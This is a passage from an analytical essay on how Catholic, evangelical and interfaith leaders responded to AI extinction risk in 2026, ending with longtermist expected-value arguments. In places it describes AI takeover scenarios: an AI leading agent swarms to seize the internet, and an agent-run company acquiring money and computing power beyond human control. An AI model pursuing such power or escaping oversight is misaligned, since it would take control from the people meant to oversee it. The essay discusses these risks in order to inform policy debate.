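### Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo

In July the Vatican hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, south of Rome. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counts about 200 participants, including 30 Nobel laureates, around 20 leading AI researchers and several former heads of state. The assembly said its work grew out of *Magnifica Humanitas*. It ended on 16 July with the signing of the Rome Declaration, whose full title is "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear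 Weapons".

The signatories warn mainly that AI inside nuclear systems can leave less time for human judgment in a crisis or displace it. Suppose a country's early-warning software reports incoming missiles and recommends a response within seconds. Officers who would once have waited for a second source now have less time to doubt the first, especially if they believe the other side's software is just as fast. A false alarm that people might have caught could then start a war. The declaration also warns of cyberattacks on strategic infrastructure, and of information warfare that destroys the shared facts on which trust and verification depend. It adds that a few states and corporations are accumulating the most advanced AI and computing power, which gives them little incentive to cooperate.

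Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar general for Rome, insisted that people, not machines or algorithms, must make the decisions on which humanity's survival depends and must keep real control over matters of life and death.

The meeting, held in the Vatican gardens, discussed AI as a threat to human survival, which is more than the advocates had obtained before. But it focused on nuclear war, a danger that the Church already knew how to think about. Software could help start such a war without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. Popes have condemned nuclear weapons for decades, and the Holy See has long opposed delegating lethal decisions to machines. Reina's rule would keep AI out of nuclear command but leave a company free to train a system that nobody could control. Like the statement on genetically modified crops, the declaration has only the authority of the people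 who signed it.

Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, said scientists had come because the Vatican could bring together a group that "arguably would not be possible otherwise", and because the pope could reach two billion people while Schmidt might reach a million. The guest list supports his first claim fairly well. The figure of two billion is generous, since the Church counts far fewer Catholics and does not know how many of them would read a declaration on nuclear command.

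### Alarm in September

Leo's advice to politicians that summer was moderate and did not require them to slow AI development. On 21 August he told a network of Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (Leo XIV, 2026, *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*). He recommended oversight at local, national and international level, partly so that no single ideology or interest dictates the values embedded in AI systems.

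Public alarm about extinction rose in September. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. Amodei warned that in six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump called the concerns a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy". A White House official later said Trump had meant that Democrats were exploiting the issue before the midterm elections, as Lotz reports in *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims* (2026).

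Catholic journalists went back to what Leo had already said. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an analysis for the Jesuit magazine America, observes that Leo was talking about a pause long before the September "pandemonium". The encyclical only partly supports this. In it, Leo wanted politicians to be able to slow AI down, whereas the pause campaigners mean would halt a particular kind of research until a condition was met. The passage read as a rebuke to the industry in May, but it seemed less radical by September, when some of the industry's own leaders were asking for much the same thing.

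On 24 September Leo spoke to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the body that Levin most wanted to hold a consultation on AGI. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026), he says AI gives reason to hope for better medicine and stronger food and energy systems. The risks he lists are surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, and demand for energy and water. He does not list extinction, which newspapers had been discussing for weeks.

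Later in the same speech, Leo called for a move from emergency response to prevention on climate change. "We cannot respond to these challenges only after disaster has already struck," he said. AI risk advocates would recognise this argument. It applies at least as well to a loss of control over AI, because people can learn from one drought how to prepare for the next, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Leo also welcomed the series of summits on climate resilience that the academy had held over two years with scientists, public authorities and religious groups. A similar series on AGI would have given Levin most of what he wanted.

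The next day Leo began a four-day visit to France with a stop at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in Paris. In a speech there, he warned about the risks of AI separated from ethics and defended human dignity from the womb until death, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV defiende en la UNESCO la vida* (2026). The Vatican had already connected the two subjects in *Antiqua et Nova*'s argument about intelligence and human worth.

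### The answer on the plane

Leo took questions from reporters on the flight back to Rome on 28 September. The Holy See's transcript, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), shows that the first question was about sexual abuse in the Church and the second about end-of-life care. AI was one of six topics in a long press conference, and his unscripted answer has less authority than even a minor speech.

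In *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (2026), Mares reports that a journalist asked Leo whether he feared that AI might cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Leo replied that he was not in "panic mode" and that he slept at night. The headline of Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa in aereo* includes "for the moment", a qualification that the English-language reports leave out. But he thought people should take the experts' concerns seriously and did not consider them "fake news" spread for financial or other gain.

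With this last remark, Leo rejected one of the most common reasons for ignoring the warnings. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had recently suggested that the panic was a way for the cybersecurity sector to generate business. Some of the encyclical's admirers had praised Leo for not repeating the industry's frightening publicity. On the plane, he treated the experts as sincere and was suspicious of Huang instead. Leo had just read that Nvidia was introducing guardrails for AI, and he pointed out that Huang was "the same one" who says there should be no limits and no government regulation.

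Leo added that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", according to *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. He said that closing one's eyes and saying it won't happen was "probably not the most responsible way" to proceed. *Papst wegen KI "nicht in Panik"*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, also quotes him as saying he wants to ensure that AI never reaches a point where it could destroy humanity or push it out of the discourse.

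If Kathpress translated him accurately, this is the closest Leo came to adopting the advocates' central concern. *Antiqua et Nova* had mentioned extinction only in connection with weapons. On the plane, asked a question that was not limited to weapons, Leo said that he himself aimed to prevent such a disaster. The second half of his sentence is also close to William Jones's fear that people will gradually lose their say to machines.

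Leo proposed a much milder remedy. He wanted political leaders, AI leaders, social organisations and associations to meet and look at "what is happening already and what could be down the road". In the remarks that reporters quoted, he did not take up the companies' call for a slowdown. When a reporter asked what the United States and China should do, he named neither country in his reply. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington days earlier to explore a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, and Levin had hoped that the Holy See would mediate between the two countries.

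### The dialogue of 30 October

A month later, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute jointly organised a meeting in the Vatican. It was roughly the kind Leo had described, though its known speakers were scientists and experts, not political leaders or AI executives. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) describes it as a chance for the Vatican's AI commission to engage with experts. Members of the commission attended, and the participants had an audience with the pope. Tegmark, whose institute co-hosted the meeting, had been one of several speakers at the Vatican in 2024 and one of eighteen people drafting an appeal there in 2025.

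In his statement for the occasion, Tegmark used the industry's own words against it, saying that leading chief executives had predicted that "AI will be in charge, not humans" and that "we'll be the first species ever to design our own descendants". He added that "with strong moral leadership" the Vatican could help to steer AI onto a better path. Catholic Culture presented this as praise for the Vatican's existing leadership, but it reads at least as much like a request for more.

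Stuart Russell said more bluntly that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines, and that they admitted there was "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeeded. He wanted them to change course before it was too late and build systems "guaranteed to remain under control".

Both men relied on what developers say about their own work. This was a sensible way to address a pope, because he does not have to endorse a forecast. If a company believes its project has a good chance of killing everyone and continues anyway, the pope can condemn it as reckless without knowing whether the company is right. The weakness is that developers disagree about the danger, and an executive who thinks it is negligible could reply that Russell's charge does not apply to him.

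Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the claims made for large language models, spoke at the private session before the audience. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of his improvised remarks, which followed talks by Tegmark, Russell and Valérie Pisano. He agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations "for what the commission might put forward". Tegmark was evidently using the meeting to put proposals to the commission, the kind of access Levin's network had lacked a year earlier. Marcus agreed most strongly with Russell that the industry's present path is untenable. He also agreed with Pisano that people were treating that path as inevitable when a different one was possible.

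Marcus also drew on his own field, saying that intelligence has many components, including verbal and mathematical abilities and the ability to move one's body. His point was scientific, but it would have been welcome to the Vatican officials present, since the Vatican had complained in its own document that engineers use the word "intelligence" too narrowly.

According to Marcus, the speakers mostly agreed with one another, and all four he named were critical of AI's current direction. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, said the meeting was valuable because it brought different perspectives into dialogue. The differences were mainly between scientists and the Church. A developer who thinks superhuman AI can be made safe might have challenged Russell's claims more than a fellow critic of AI would.

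### How Leo responded to the scientists

Leo began by telling the participants that he thought they shared a certain unease about the development of AI. He said people recognise the direction they should take but are not doing enough to move forward (Leo XIV). He was grateful to them "for sharing your concerns, as well as your ideas and proposals", in the English text quoted by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He then made five points, citing paragraphs of his encyclical for each. He had presumably prepared them before the morning's session, so where they match what the scientists said, they show that he agreed, not that the session had changed his mind.

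| What the scientists said | What Leo said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's present path is not inevitable | Its future "is not pre-determined" | Adopted |
| AI systems must stay under control | A reliable system is worth more than a powerful one that nobody can adequately control | Partly adopted |
| Executives predict that AI will be in charge | People must never delegate certain decisions | Restated |
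| Executives speak of designing humanity's descendants | Machines are tools, not persons | Restated |
| Developers must abandon the path to superhuman machines | People must reject AI's applications "when necessary" | Restated more weakly |
| Success could kill everyone | Not in the five points | Left aside |

The most significant line for the advocates is Leo's statement that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an "exceptionally powerful" one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. This is close to Russell's reason for wanting a different kind of AI. However, Leo ranked the two kinds of system and did not say that building the second should be prohibited. He also did not cite the encyclical for this sentence, so for now it has only the authority of a speech. If he repeated it in later documents, it would become a much better basis for a campaign than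 anything in *Magnifica Humanitas* about "dominating humanity".

In his first point, Leo also criticized the AI race, which the Future of Life Institute has attacked for years. The institute objects that a race leaves no time to make systems safe, while Leo objected that people who think only of winning forget "those who are left behind". Companies could meet the institute's objection by slowing down until their systems were safe, but still keep all the benefits for rich countries. They could also share a dangerous system with everyone, which would meet Leo's objection but not the institute's.

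Leo and Tegmark used nearly the same words about machines for different purposes. In 2025 Tegmark had hoped for an encyclical stating that AI should be "our tool, not our master". Leo said that machines are "tools, not persons". Tegmark was concerned with who has power, while Leo was describing what a machine is. Leo was arguing against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave anyone the systems harm to confront "a faceless entity". The September 2025 appeal had also called for a ban on legal personhood, so Leo and the advocates want the same law on this point. Even under such a law, a machine could still escape its owner's control.

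Leo's third point treats the loss of human control as a problem of delegation. He gave the example of a person who risks becoming a mere data point when their name goes on a target list or into a border control database. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This requirement would rule out much of what Tegmark's executives predict, if AI comes to be in charge because people hand over authority to it, but it has the same gap as the encyclical's rule against delegation.

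The most striking omission from Leo's address is extinction. Russell had raised it plainly, and a month earlier Leo had been willing to discuss it with journalists on the plane. He may have wanted a prepared text to stay within what he had already taught, which would also explain the frequent references to the encyclical. He may also have thought he shouldn't go further at an event his academy had organised with a campaigning group, since reporters could have described his remarks as a papal endorsement of the group's forecast. He could have had either reason without doubting what he said on the plane.

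Leo's fourth point was that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, especially for those most in need. Russell and Tegmark did not discuss this, at least in their published statements. Advocates do not generally oppose such access, but their policies can conflict with it. A government that restricts the most capable systems may also delay the medicine or teaching that poorer countries hope to get from them, and would have to show that the restriction was worth the delay.

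Marcus endorsed all five points and called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". He had told the private meeting that he agreed with Russell, so he evidently saw no conflict between Russell's position and the five points. Someone who rejects Russell's forecast could accept the points just as easily. They are therefore a good basis for a broad coalition, but endorsing them is weak evidence that a member wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

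Leo called his last point perhaps the most urgent. He wanted international institutions able to put known ethical principles into practice, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain "appropriate remedies for any harm caused". The September 2025 appeal had also asked for an independent international institution, but one with powers to enforce a treaty. Remedies make sense for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a job or a visa, but they are no use after human extinction, so an institution meant to prevent extinction would need the power to stop a project before it harmed anyone. Leo did not ask for that power, though his wording allows for it because he wanted oversight of AI's development as well as its use.

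He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons".

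## American evangelicals and interfaith groups

Evangelicals, the Protestants who put most weight on the Bible and personal conversion, have no equivalent of the pope. No single person speaks for all Muslims, Jews or Buddhists either. An AI risk advocate who wants support from these groups has to approach denominations, pastors, scholars and informal networks, none of which can make commitments for the others.

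The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, is made up of self-governing churches that send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting to vote on resolutions. A resolution records the view of most of that year's messengers, but no church has to adopt it, and a pastor who disagrees with a resolution on AI can preach against it.

The value of an evangelical endorsement therefore depends on the following and connections of the person who gives it. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Donald Trump's first inauguration, and that Johnnie Moore sat on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign. A campaigner trying to reach the Trump White House might find them more useful than a pope. But Moore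 also founded a public relations firm, and his Congress of Christian Leaders is not a denomination, so his signature is poor evidence of what evangelicals generally believe.

This arrangement helps campaigners because if one leader refuses, they can ask another. The Alliance for Secure AI recruits clergy directly. On its page for faith leaders, Secure AI Now, it tells those who feel they don't know enough about AI that they need only be "a faithful witness", and it offers an eight-week study for small groups. But opponents of regulation can recruit pastors just as easily.

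### What Protestant leaders asked for

Southern Baptists took up AI early. In 2019 their public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, released a statement of principles endorsed by about 65 leading evangelicals (Christianity Today, 2019). In June 2023 the messengers who represent Southern Baptist churches passed their own resolution on AI in New Orleans. A spokesperson for the commission called it the first definitive statement on AI ethics by a national denomination (*SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, The Baptist Paper, 2023). The resolution does not bind the churches, but Alford (2023) wrote in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* that it would guide church leaders and the denomination's lobbyists.

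The Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* asks civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment", and objects to companies that sacrifice human dignity to profit. The convention's messengers, or delegates, expect AI to surpass human ability "in particular ways", but the resolution does not mention extinction or loss of control. They want to approach AI with "eschatological hope", meaning confidence in how God will bring history to a close, and the resolution ends by confessing that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way".

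A Southern Baptist could easily take that last point as a reason not to worry about extinction. A LessWrong reader guessed that a similar belief explained Leo XIV's silence about extinction, an explanation that fits Southern Baptists better than it fits the pope. But the belief concerns only how the world finally ends, so it is compatible with AI killing a great many people before then. An advocate speaking to Southern Baptists might do better to talk about catastrophe than about extinction.

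Moore and Rodriguez came closer to the advocates' concerns in their May 2025 letter to President Trump. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders behind it when it came out, and about thirty people have signed the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute. They include the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and a man who gives his position as "Christian and father". The signatories wanted Trump to have a new or existing advisory council consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, with people of faith and ethicists taking part.

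The letter raises the possibility of extinction only briefly. The signatories see "potential peril" as AGI approaches, and they quote Sam Altman of OpenAI suggesting that AI might end the world. They also tell Trump that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders have warned of "massive human suffering". The best-known such warning, a one-sentence statement from 2023, used the word "extinction".

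The letter differs most from the advocates' position on speed. The signatories did not want to slow AI down, and wrote of the race, "There is no alternative. We must win." Yet they opposed building smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control, which Perrigo points out set them apart from White House advisers who dismissed the risk of AI escaping control. Wanting to win is compatible with opposing such machines if the race is for useful tools. If building one were the quickest way to win, the signatories would have to choose between the two goals. Five months later Moore signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which suggests he would choose not to build it.

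Perrigo also reports that representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists. Moore explained his reasons in an AFP interview carried by Business Report (2025). He thought it "very perilous" for individuals to assume "godlike powers" and make decisions for everyone else. He wanted leaders to draw on the wisdom that religions have built over centuries.

Later letters dealt with narrower questions that Congress could settle. In November 2025 a coalition of 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and a separate coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals asked the House to rein in AI chatbots, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*. The copy of the first letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI safety non-profit, shows that the signatories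 included several rabbis, a Latter-day Saint editor and an officer of the conservative group Liberty Counsel Action. They disagree about a great deal, but they could all oppose overriding state laws without holding a view on superintelligence.

In April 2026 twenty religious leaders wrote to Congress that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine". They complained that the Pentagon's existing rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", is ill-defined and that the defence secretary can change it at any time without asking Congress (Axios, 2026). In Geneva, the Holy See's diplomats had made much the same complaint about vague wording.

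### The warnings of September 2026

The subject of human extinction became harder for Protestants to avoid in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, published by the independent news service Baptist News Global, Monte (2026) told readers who remember every failed prophecy of doom that their suspicion was "a form of stewardship", then asked them to consider Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction.

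Monte argues from scripture. Baptists count the cost, and they know the parable of the shepherd who leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one, "because one is not a rounding error". The parable does not quite fit, since the shepherd knows that a sheep is missing, whereas Hubinger was estimating the chance of losing the whole flock. But it gives Baptist readers a familiar reason not to dismiss an unlikely danger.

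Russell Moore (not Johnnie Moore) once led the Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission. In his Christianity Today column *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) observed that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares. He was writing for people who distrust technology executives, and as his title suggests, he asked them only to accept that unpleasant people can be right about a danger.

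In Britain, Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distrust. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, he said he was "a little cynical" about companies calling for caution just as their share prices looked shaky. He noted that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years.

Other British Christians interviewed by the newspaper doubted the forecast itself. The research scientist John Wyatt thought talk of human extinction "seems overblown", though he expected powerful AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, said the inevitability of superintelligence is a myth based on a materialist worldview. He added that robots need electricity and humans do not. That would matter in a war of attrition, but much less if a machine released a virus. David Wilkinson,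 an astrophysicist and minister, cited the Tower of Babel, as Leo had in his encyclical, and blamed hype from both utopians and people who fear Armageddon.

### Statements across faiths

Interfaith groups have to find wording that people with incompatible beliefs can sign, and in doing so they rarely keep references to extinction. Sajid Javid, a former home secretary, chaired a meeting of thirty faith and belief leaders shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Google hosted the meeting, and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Pontifical Academy for Life, both already involved in the Rome Call, supported it, according to Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence*.

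After the meeting at Google, participants wrote to the science minister, Michelle Donelan, asking to take part in national and international discussions of AI. They wanted accountability, ethical guidelines and better public understanding, and they planned a commission on AI for faith and civil society. They wrote that AI raises "significant ethical and arguably existential questions". Because the letter came from clergy, "existential" may well refer to the meaning of life rather than its survival. They admitted that they might not be experts, but argued that religious groups are often the first to notice harm to particular communities. They also warned that commercial interests could outweigh ethical ones.

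The Christian and Jewish leaders who signed a statement in Rome in October 2025 agreed on five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, human dignity, and the common good. Christian Daily reported that they also asked for independent evaluation. Kim calls their statement "only a beginning" and describes a second meeting in Athens in May 2026, to which the organisers invited leaders of other faiths. The American Security Foundation convened the Rome summit. One member of the group said that atheists help to fund the foundation because they too want AI models to be neutral about religion, according to Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025). Secular funders therefore support interfaith work on biased chatbots as well as on superintelligence.

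The G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious voices to the G20 governments, produced its first formal policy paper on AI in May 2026. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026) surveys the concerns of ten traditions and of interfaith groups. William Jones, who runs the Future of Life Institute's religious programme, was one of the three lead writers. The draft describes his institute's work at length, including its call for a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence, but does not recommend that governments adopt such a ban. Its recommendations to governments cover freedom of religion, legal personhood, a task force on children, and an international standard that would include regulatory oversight and a ban on autonomous weapons. The draft also recommends that religious communities teach people about AI and test whether models describe each faith as its own followers would.

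Those recommendations are better evidence of what interfaith groups can agree on than the signatures on the institute's own statement. Jones was in a good position to argue for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the draft left it out. The forum may have thought it unwise to ask for a ban in a paper meant for the Trump administration, which held the G20 presidency and wanted faster innovation.

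Members of several faiths contributed to the survey. Mayssoun Olabi, a Muslim journalist, describes AI as one of many technologies that people resisted at first, and argues that what matters is whether people use it appropriately. She does not want Muslims to rely on AI for religious rulings, because it lacks deep scholarship and life experience and cannot confidently tell truth from error. Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar, warns against systems that become instruments of power or are almost worshipped.

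David Zvi Kalman, who studies Jewish thought and technology, expects Judaism's most distinctive contribution to come from practice rather than theology. Jewish communities already decide for themselves how to limit technology on the Sabbath, and they adapt those limits as devices change while keeping the day of rest. The same method could help a synagogue decide whether its school may use chatbots. It would help much less with a system that endangers everyone, because one community's restraint doesn't protect anyone if a company elsewhere goes ahead. Kalman also observes that recent wars, and the use of AI in them, occupy Jewish leaders' attention.

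Some Buddhists come closest to the advocates' views. Richardson, whose contributors include the head of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, reports that Western-influenced Buddhists often emphasise existential risks and see AI as amplifying greed and ignorance. Some Eastern Buddhists are more interested in how people and machines might develop together, and even welcome robot monks. In October 2025 the Dalai Lama brought together more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers to discuss minds, AI and ethics. Many Buddhists want laws that protect human attention, and they often doubt that machines could be conscious.

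None of these people can speak for a whole religion, and the draft acknowledges that some of its entries record only individual members' views. Its entry on Shinto, a Japanese religion, names only Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese politician. Tang proposes modelling AI on *kami*, the spirits that guard a particular river or village, so that each system would serve one locality and answer to it. The proposal is an interesting alternative to a single all-powerful AI, but it is weak evidence of what Shinto priests think.

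### The statement against AI personhood

In December 2026 religious leaders jointly signed "Against Personhood for AI". Delaware and Argentina were considering proposals to recognise companies run by AI agents, and "Against Personhood for AI" objected that this pointed towards treating AI systems as legal persons. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Several US bishops protest legal ‘personhood’ for AI* that the Faith Family Technology Network organised the statement. The network dates from 2025 and is sponsored by the Institute for Family Studies, a Virginia research organisation that works on marriage and family life.

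The sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, is mainly interested in the family, not AI safety. Its *Family First Technology Initiative* page describes a programme that studies how devices and AI affect American homes. The institute has ties to AI risk advocates, including the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which are listed with it among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but nothing suggests that those groups organised the personhood statement.

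Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI* counts fifteen Catholic bishops among the signatories. Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting ‘AI personhood’* (2026) puts the total at nearly 150, while WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) reports more than 200, perhaps because people were still signing. The signatories include the archbishops of San Francisco and Denver, a co-chairman of Meta's Oversight Board and members of OpenAI's staff.

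The signatories call AI personhood a "category error". They argue that personhood belongs to living beings, and that many of their traditions trace it to an immortal soul or a breath of life from God. They say AI systems are "made, not born", so a humanlike manner does not make them persons. This is incomplete as a legal argument, because courts have treated corporations as legal persons for centuries without believing that they have souls. A Delaware legislator could reply that an AI-run company would be a person only in that sense. The better argument, which Leo made in October and Richardson's draft also makes, is that personhood could let the people behind a system escape responsibility for it.

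AI risk advocates have a further reason to support the statement. A company run entirely by an AI agent could hold money, sign contracts and rent computing power, with no human manager who could be ordered to stop. An agent with the wrong goals could use these abilities to pursue them. The signatories could oppose the proposals without believing in that danger.

### The Antichrist and the regulators

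Religious language can also be used against AI risk advocates. In September and October 2025 Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule the world before Christ returns. The Guardian and The Washington Post obtained recordings.

Thiel accepts that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI could be catastrophic, but he is more afraid of what frightened people will agree to. He argues that only a worldwide authority could stop dangerous research everywhere, and that nobody could escape it if it became a tyranny. He therefore expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising safety. He cites Paul's warning in 1 Thessalonians that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He thinks people in an earlier century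 would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today it would be someone who wants to stop science. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of this type.

The political half of this argument does not depend on the Bible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped found the study of existential risk, considered in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* whether surviving some inventions might require extremely intrusive surveillance and much stronger global governance. In the same month as Thiel's first lectures, Tegmark and others asked in their appeal to Leo for a treaty and an institution able to enforce it. Advocates can answer that inspectors who monitor a few very large data centres would not amount to a world government, just as nuclear inspectors do not. They would still have to explain what would keep the inspectors'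 powers from growing.

The religious half of Thiel's argument is weaker. The first letter of John says that many antichrists have already come, and identifies them by their denial of Christ, not by their views on science. Thiel also emphasizes the *katechon*, a restrainer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians who holds back the "man of lawlessness". The theologian Augustine admitted in *The City of God* that he did not know what Paul meant, and anyone who identifies the restrainer with a particular country or policy is guessing.

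Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who has known Thiel for decades, objects to treating the restrainer, or *katechon*, as a political programme. Thiel takes much of his interest in the *katechon* from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who feared a world state and joined the Nazi party. Palaver wrote critically about Schmitt in the 1990s and argued that the *katechon* holds violence back only by using violence itself. On that view, a state or company strong enough to keep the Antichrist out could become much like him.

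Catholic teaching is also hard to reconcile with Thiel's suspicion of global institutions. John XXIII called for a worldwide public authority in 1963, and Benedict XVI repeated the call in 2009, though both wanted it to leave smaller bodies free to do their own work. The catechism describes the Antichrist's deception as an apparent solution to people's problems in exchange for abandoning the truth. A global regulator that promised perfect safety might fit this description, but so might a company that promised that superintelligence would end disease and death. The second possibility is awkward for Thiel because he has invested in AI and surveillance.

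Some Christians see AI itself as the end-times threat. Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, began a sermon in the autumn of 2026 with the Book of Revelation and warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He told Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal (*AI Has a God Problem*, 2026) that his members' questions had prompted the sermon. He said that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had not heard so much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

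The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, puts a similar idea in less apocalyptic terms. The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025) promotes his conversation with Moore as explaining why AI feels "less like a tool and more like a presence". Leo and the December signatories, by contrast, insist that AI is only a tool that people have made. Kingsnorth also discussed whether people can resist "the machine" and how religious communities might do so.

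Hutchinson and Thiel read the same prophecies, but Hutchinson could see a treaty to stop superintelligence as resistance to a machine that wants to be God, while Thiel could see it as a step towards the Antichrist's government. Neither reading helps a legislator decide, because events could not easily prove either one wrong. It is also unclear whether Hutchinson's reading helps AI risk advocates. He said that when people hear others predicting doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". A churchgoer who expects the disaster because scripture foretold it may fear AI but see no point in writing to Congress.

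## Where Catholic ethics and existential-risk reasoning agree and conflict

Catholics and AI risk advocates both make moral arguments that outsiders can examine, whereas legislators cannot use prophecy to judge how much to fear AI. The best-known secular argument multiplies the number of people who might live by the chance that they will. Catholic moral theology holds that certain acts are always wrong, however much good would come of them. Supporters of either approach could back a treaty on superintelligence, but they would disagree about whether it is acceptable to lie to get one and whether machines could ever be worthy successors to humanity.

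### The expected-value case

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. An influential argument that uses this idea comes from Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It has five premises:

1. A good human life has positive value, and two such lives have twice the value of one.
2. The value of a life does not depend on when the person lives, or on whether that person already exists.
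3. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live in the future.
4. The right way to value an uncertain benefit is to multiply it by its probability.
5. People alive now can make extinction less likely.

If all five are true, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction does more good, in expectation, than almost any other way of helping people.

Bostrom presents the claims about value as simplifying assumptions. To estimate how many people could live in the future, he supposes that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. With lives of about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, not counting anyone who might live in space or as software.

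Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that pain does not matter less because it is further away in time. In their example, someone must choose between sparing one person torture in ten years and sparing two people the same torture in a hundred years. They think it is clear that one should spare the two. They also argue that the expected number of future people is very large even if humanity's survival is doubtful. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number is 10¹⁴.

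Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further and argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. One objection is that nobody can predict an action's effects a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world last once they begin. Extinction is permanent, and an AI system that gained complete power might keep it for as long as civilisation lasted, so lowering the chance of either has a lasting effect.

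Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, discusses his book *The Precipice* in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview of the same name. He compares humanity today to a traveller on a narrow ledge, with almost no limit to what it could achieve if it gets past.

### What the numbers support

Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. It would probably make no difference to whether humanity survived, but it would have a 1% chance of saving everybody. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, it would save 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.

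The smaller figure is enough to make the treaty a national priority. The US government values reductions in the risk of death at around $10 million per statistical life. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill used that figure to argue that Americans are already willing to pay an enormous amount to avoid extinction. For about 340 million Americans, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 3.4 million statistical lives, worth $34 trillion, or roughly the country's annual output. No government could spend that much on a treaty, but it wouldn't need a theory about future generations to take a 10% risk very seriously.

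Someone comparing causes is more likely to need the larger figure. Greaves and MacAskill assume, cautiously, that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that spending $1 billion well would cut that chance by a hundredth. The spending would then lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000.

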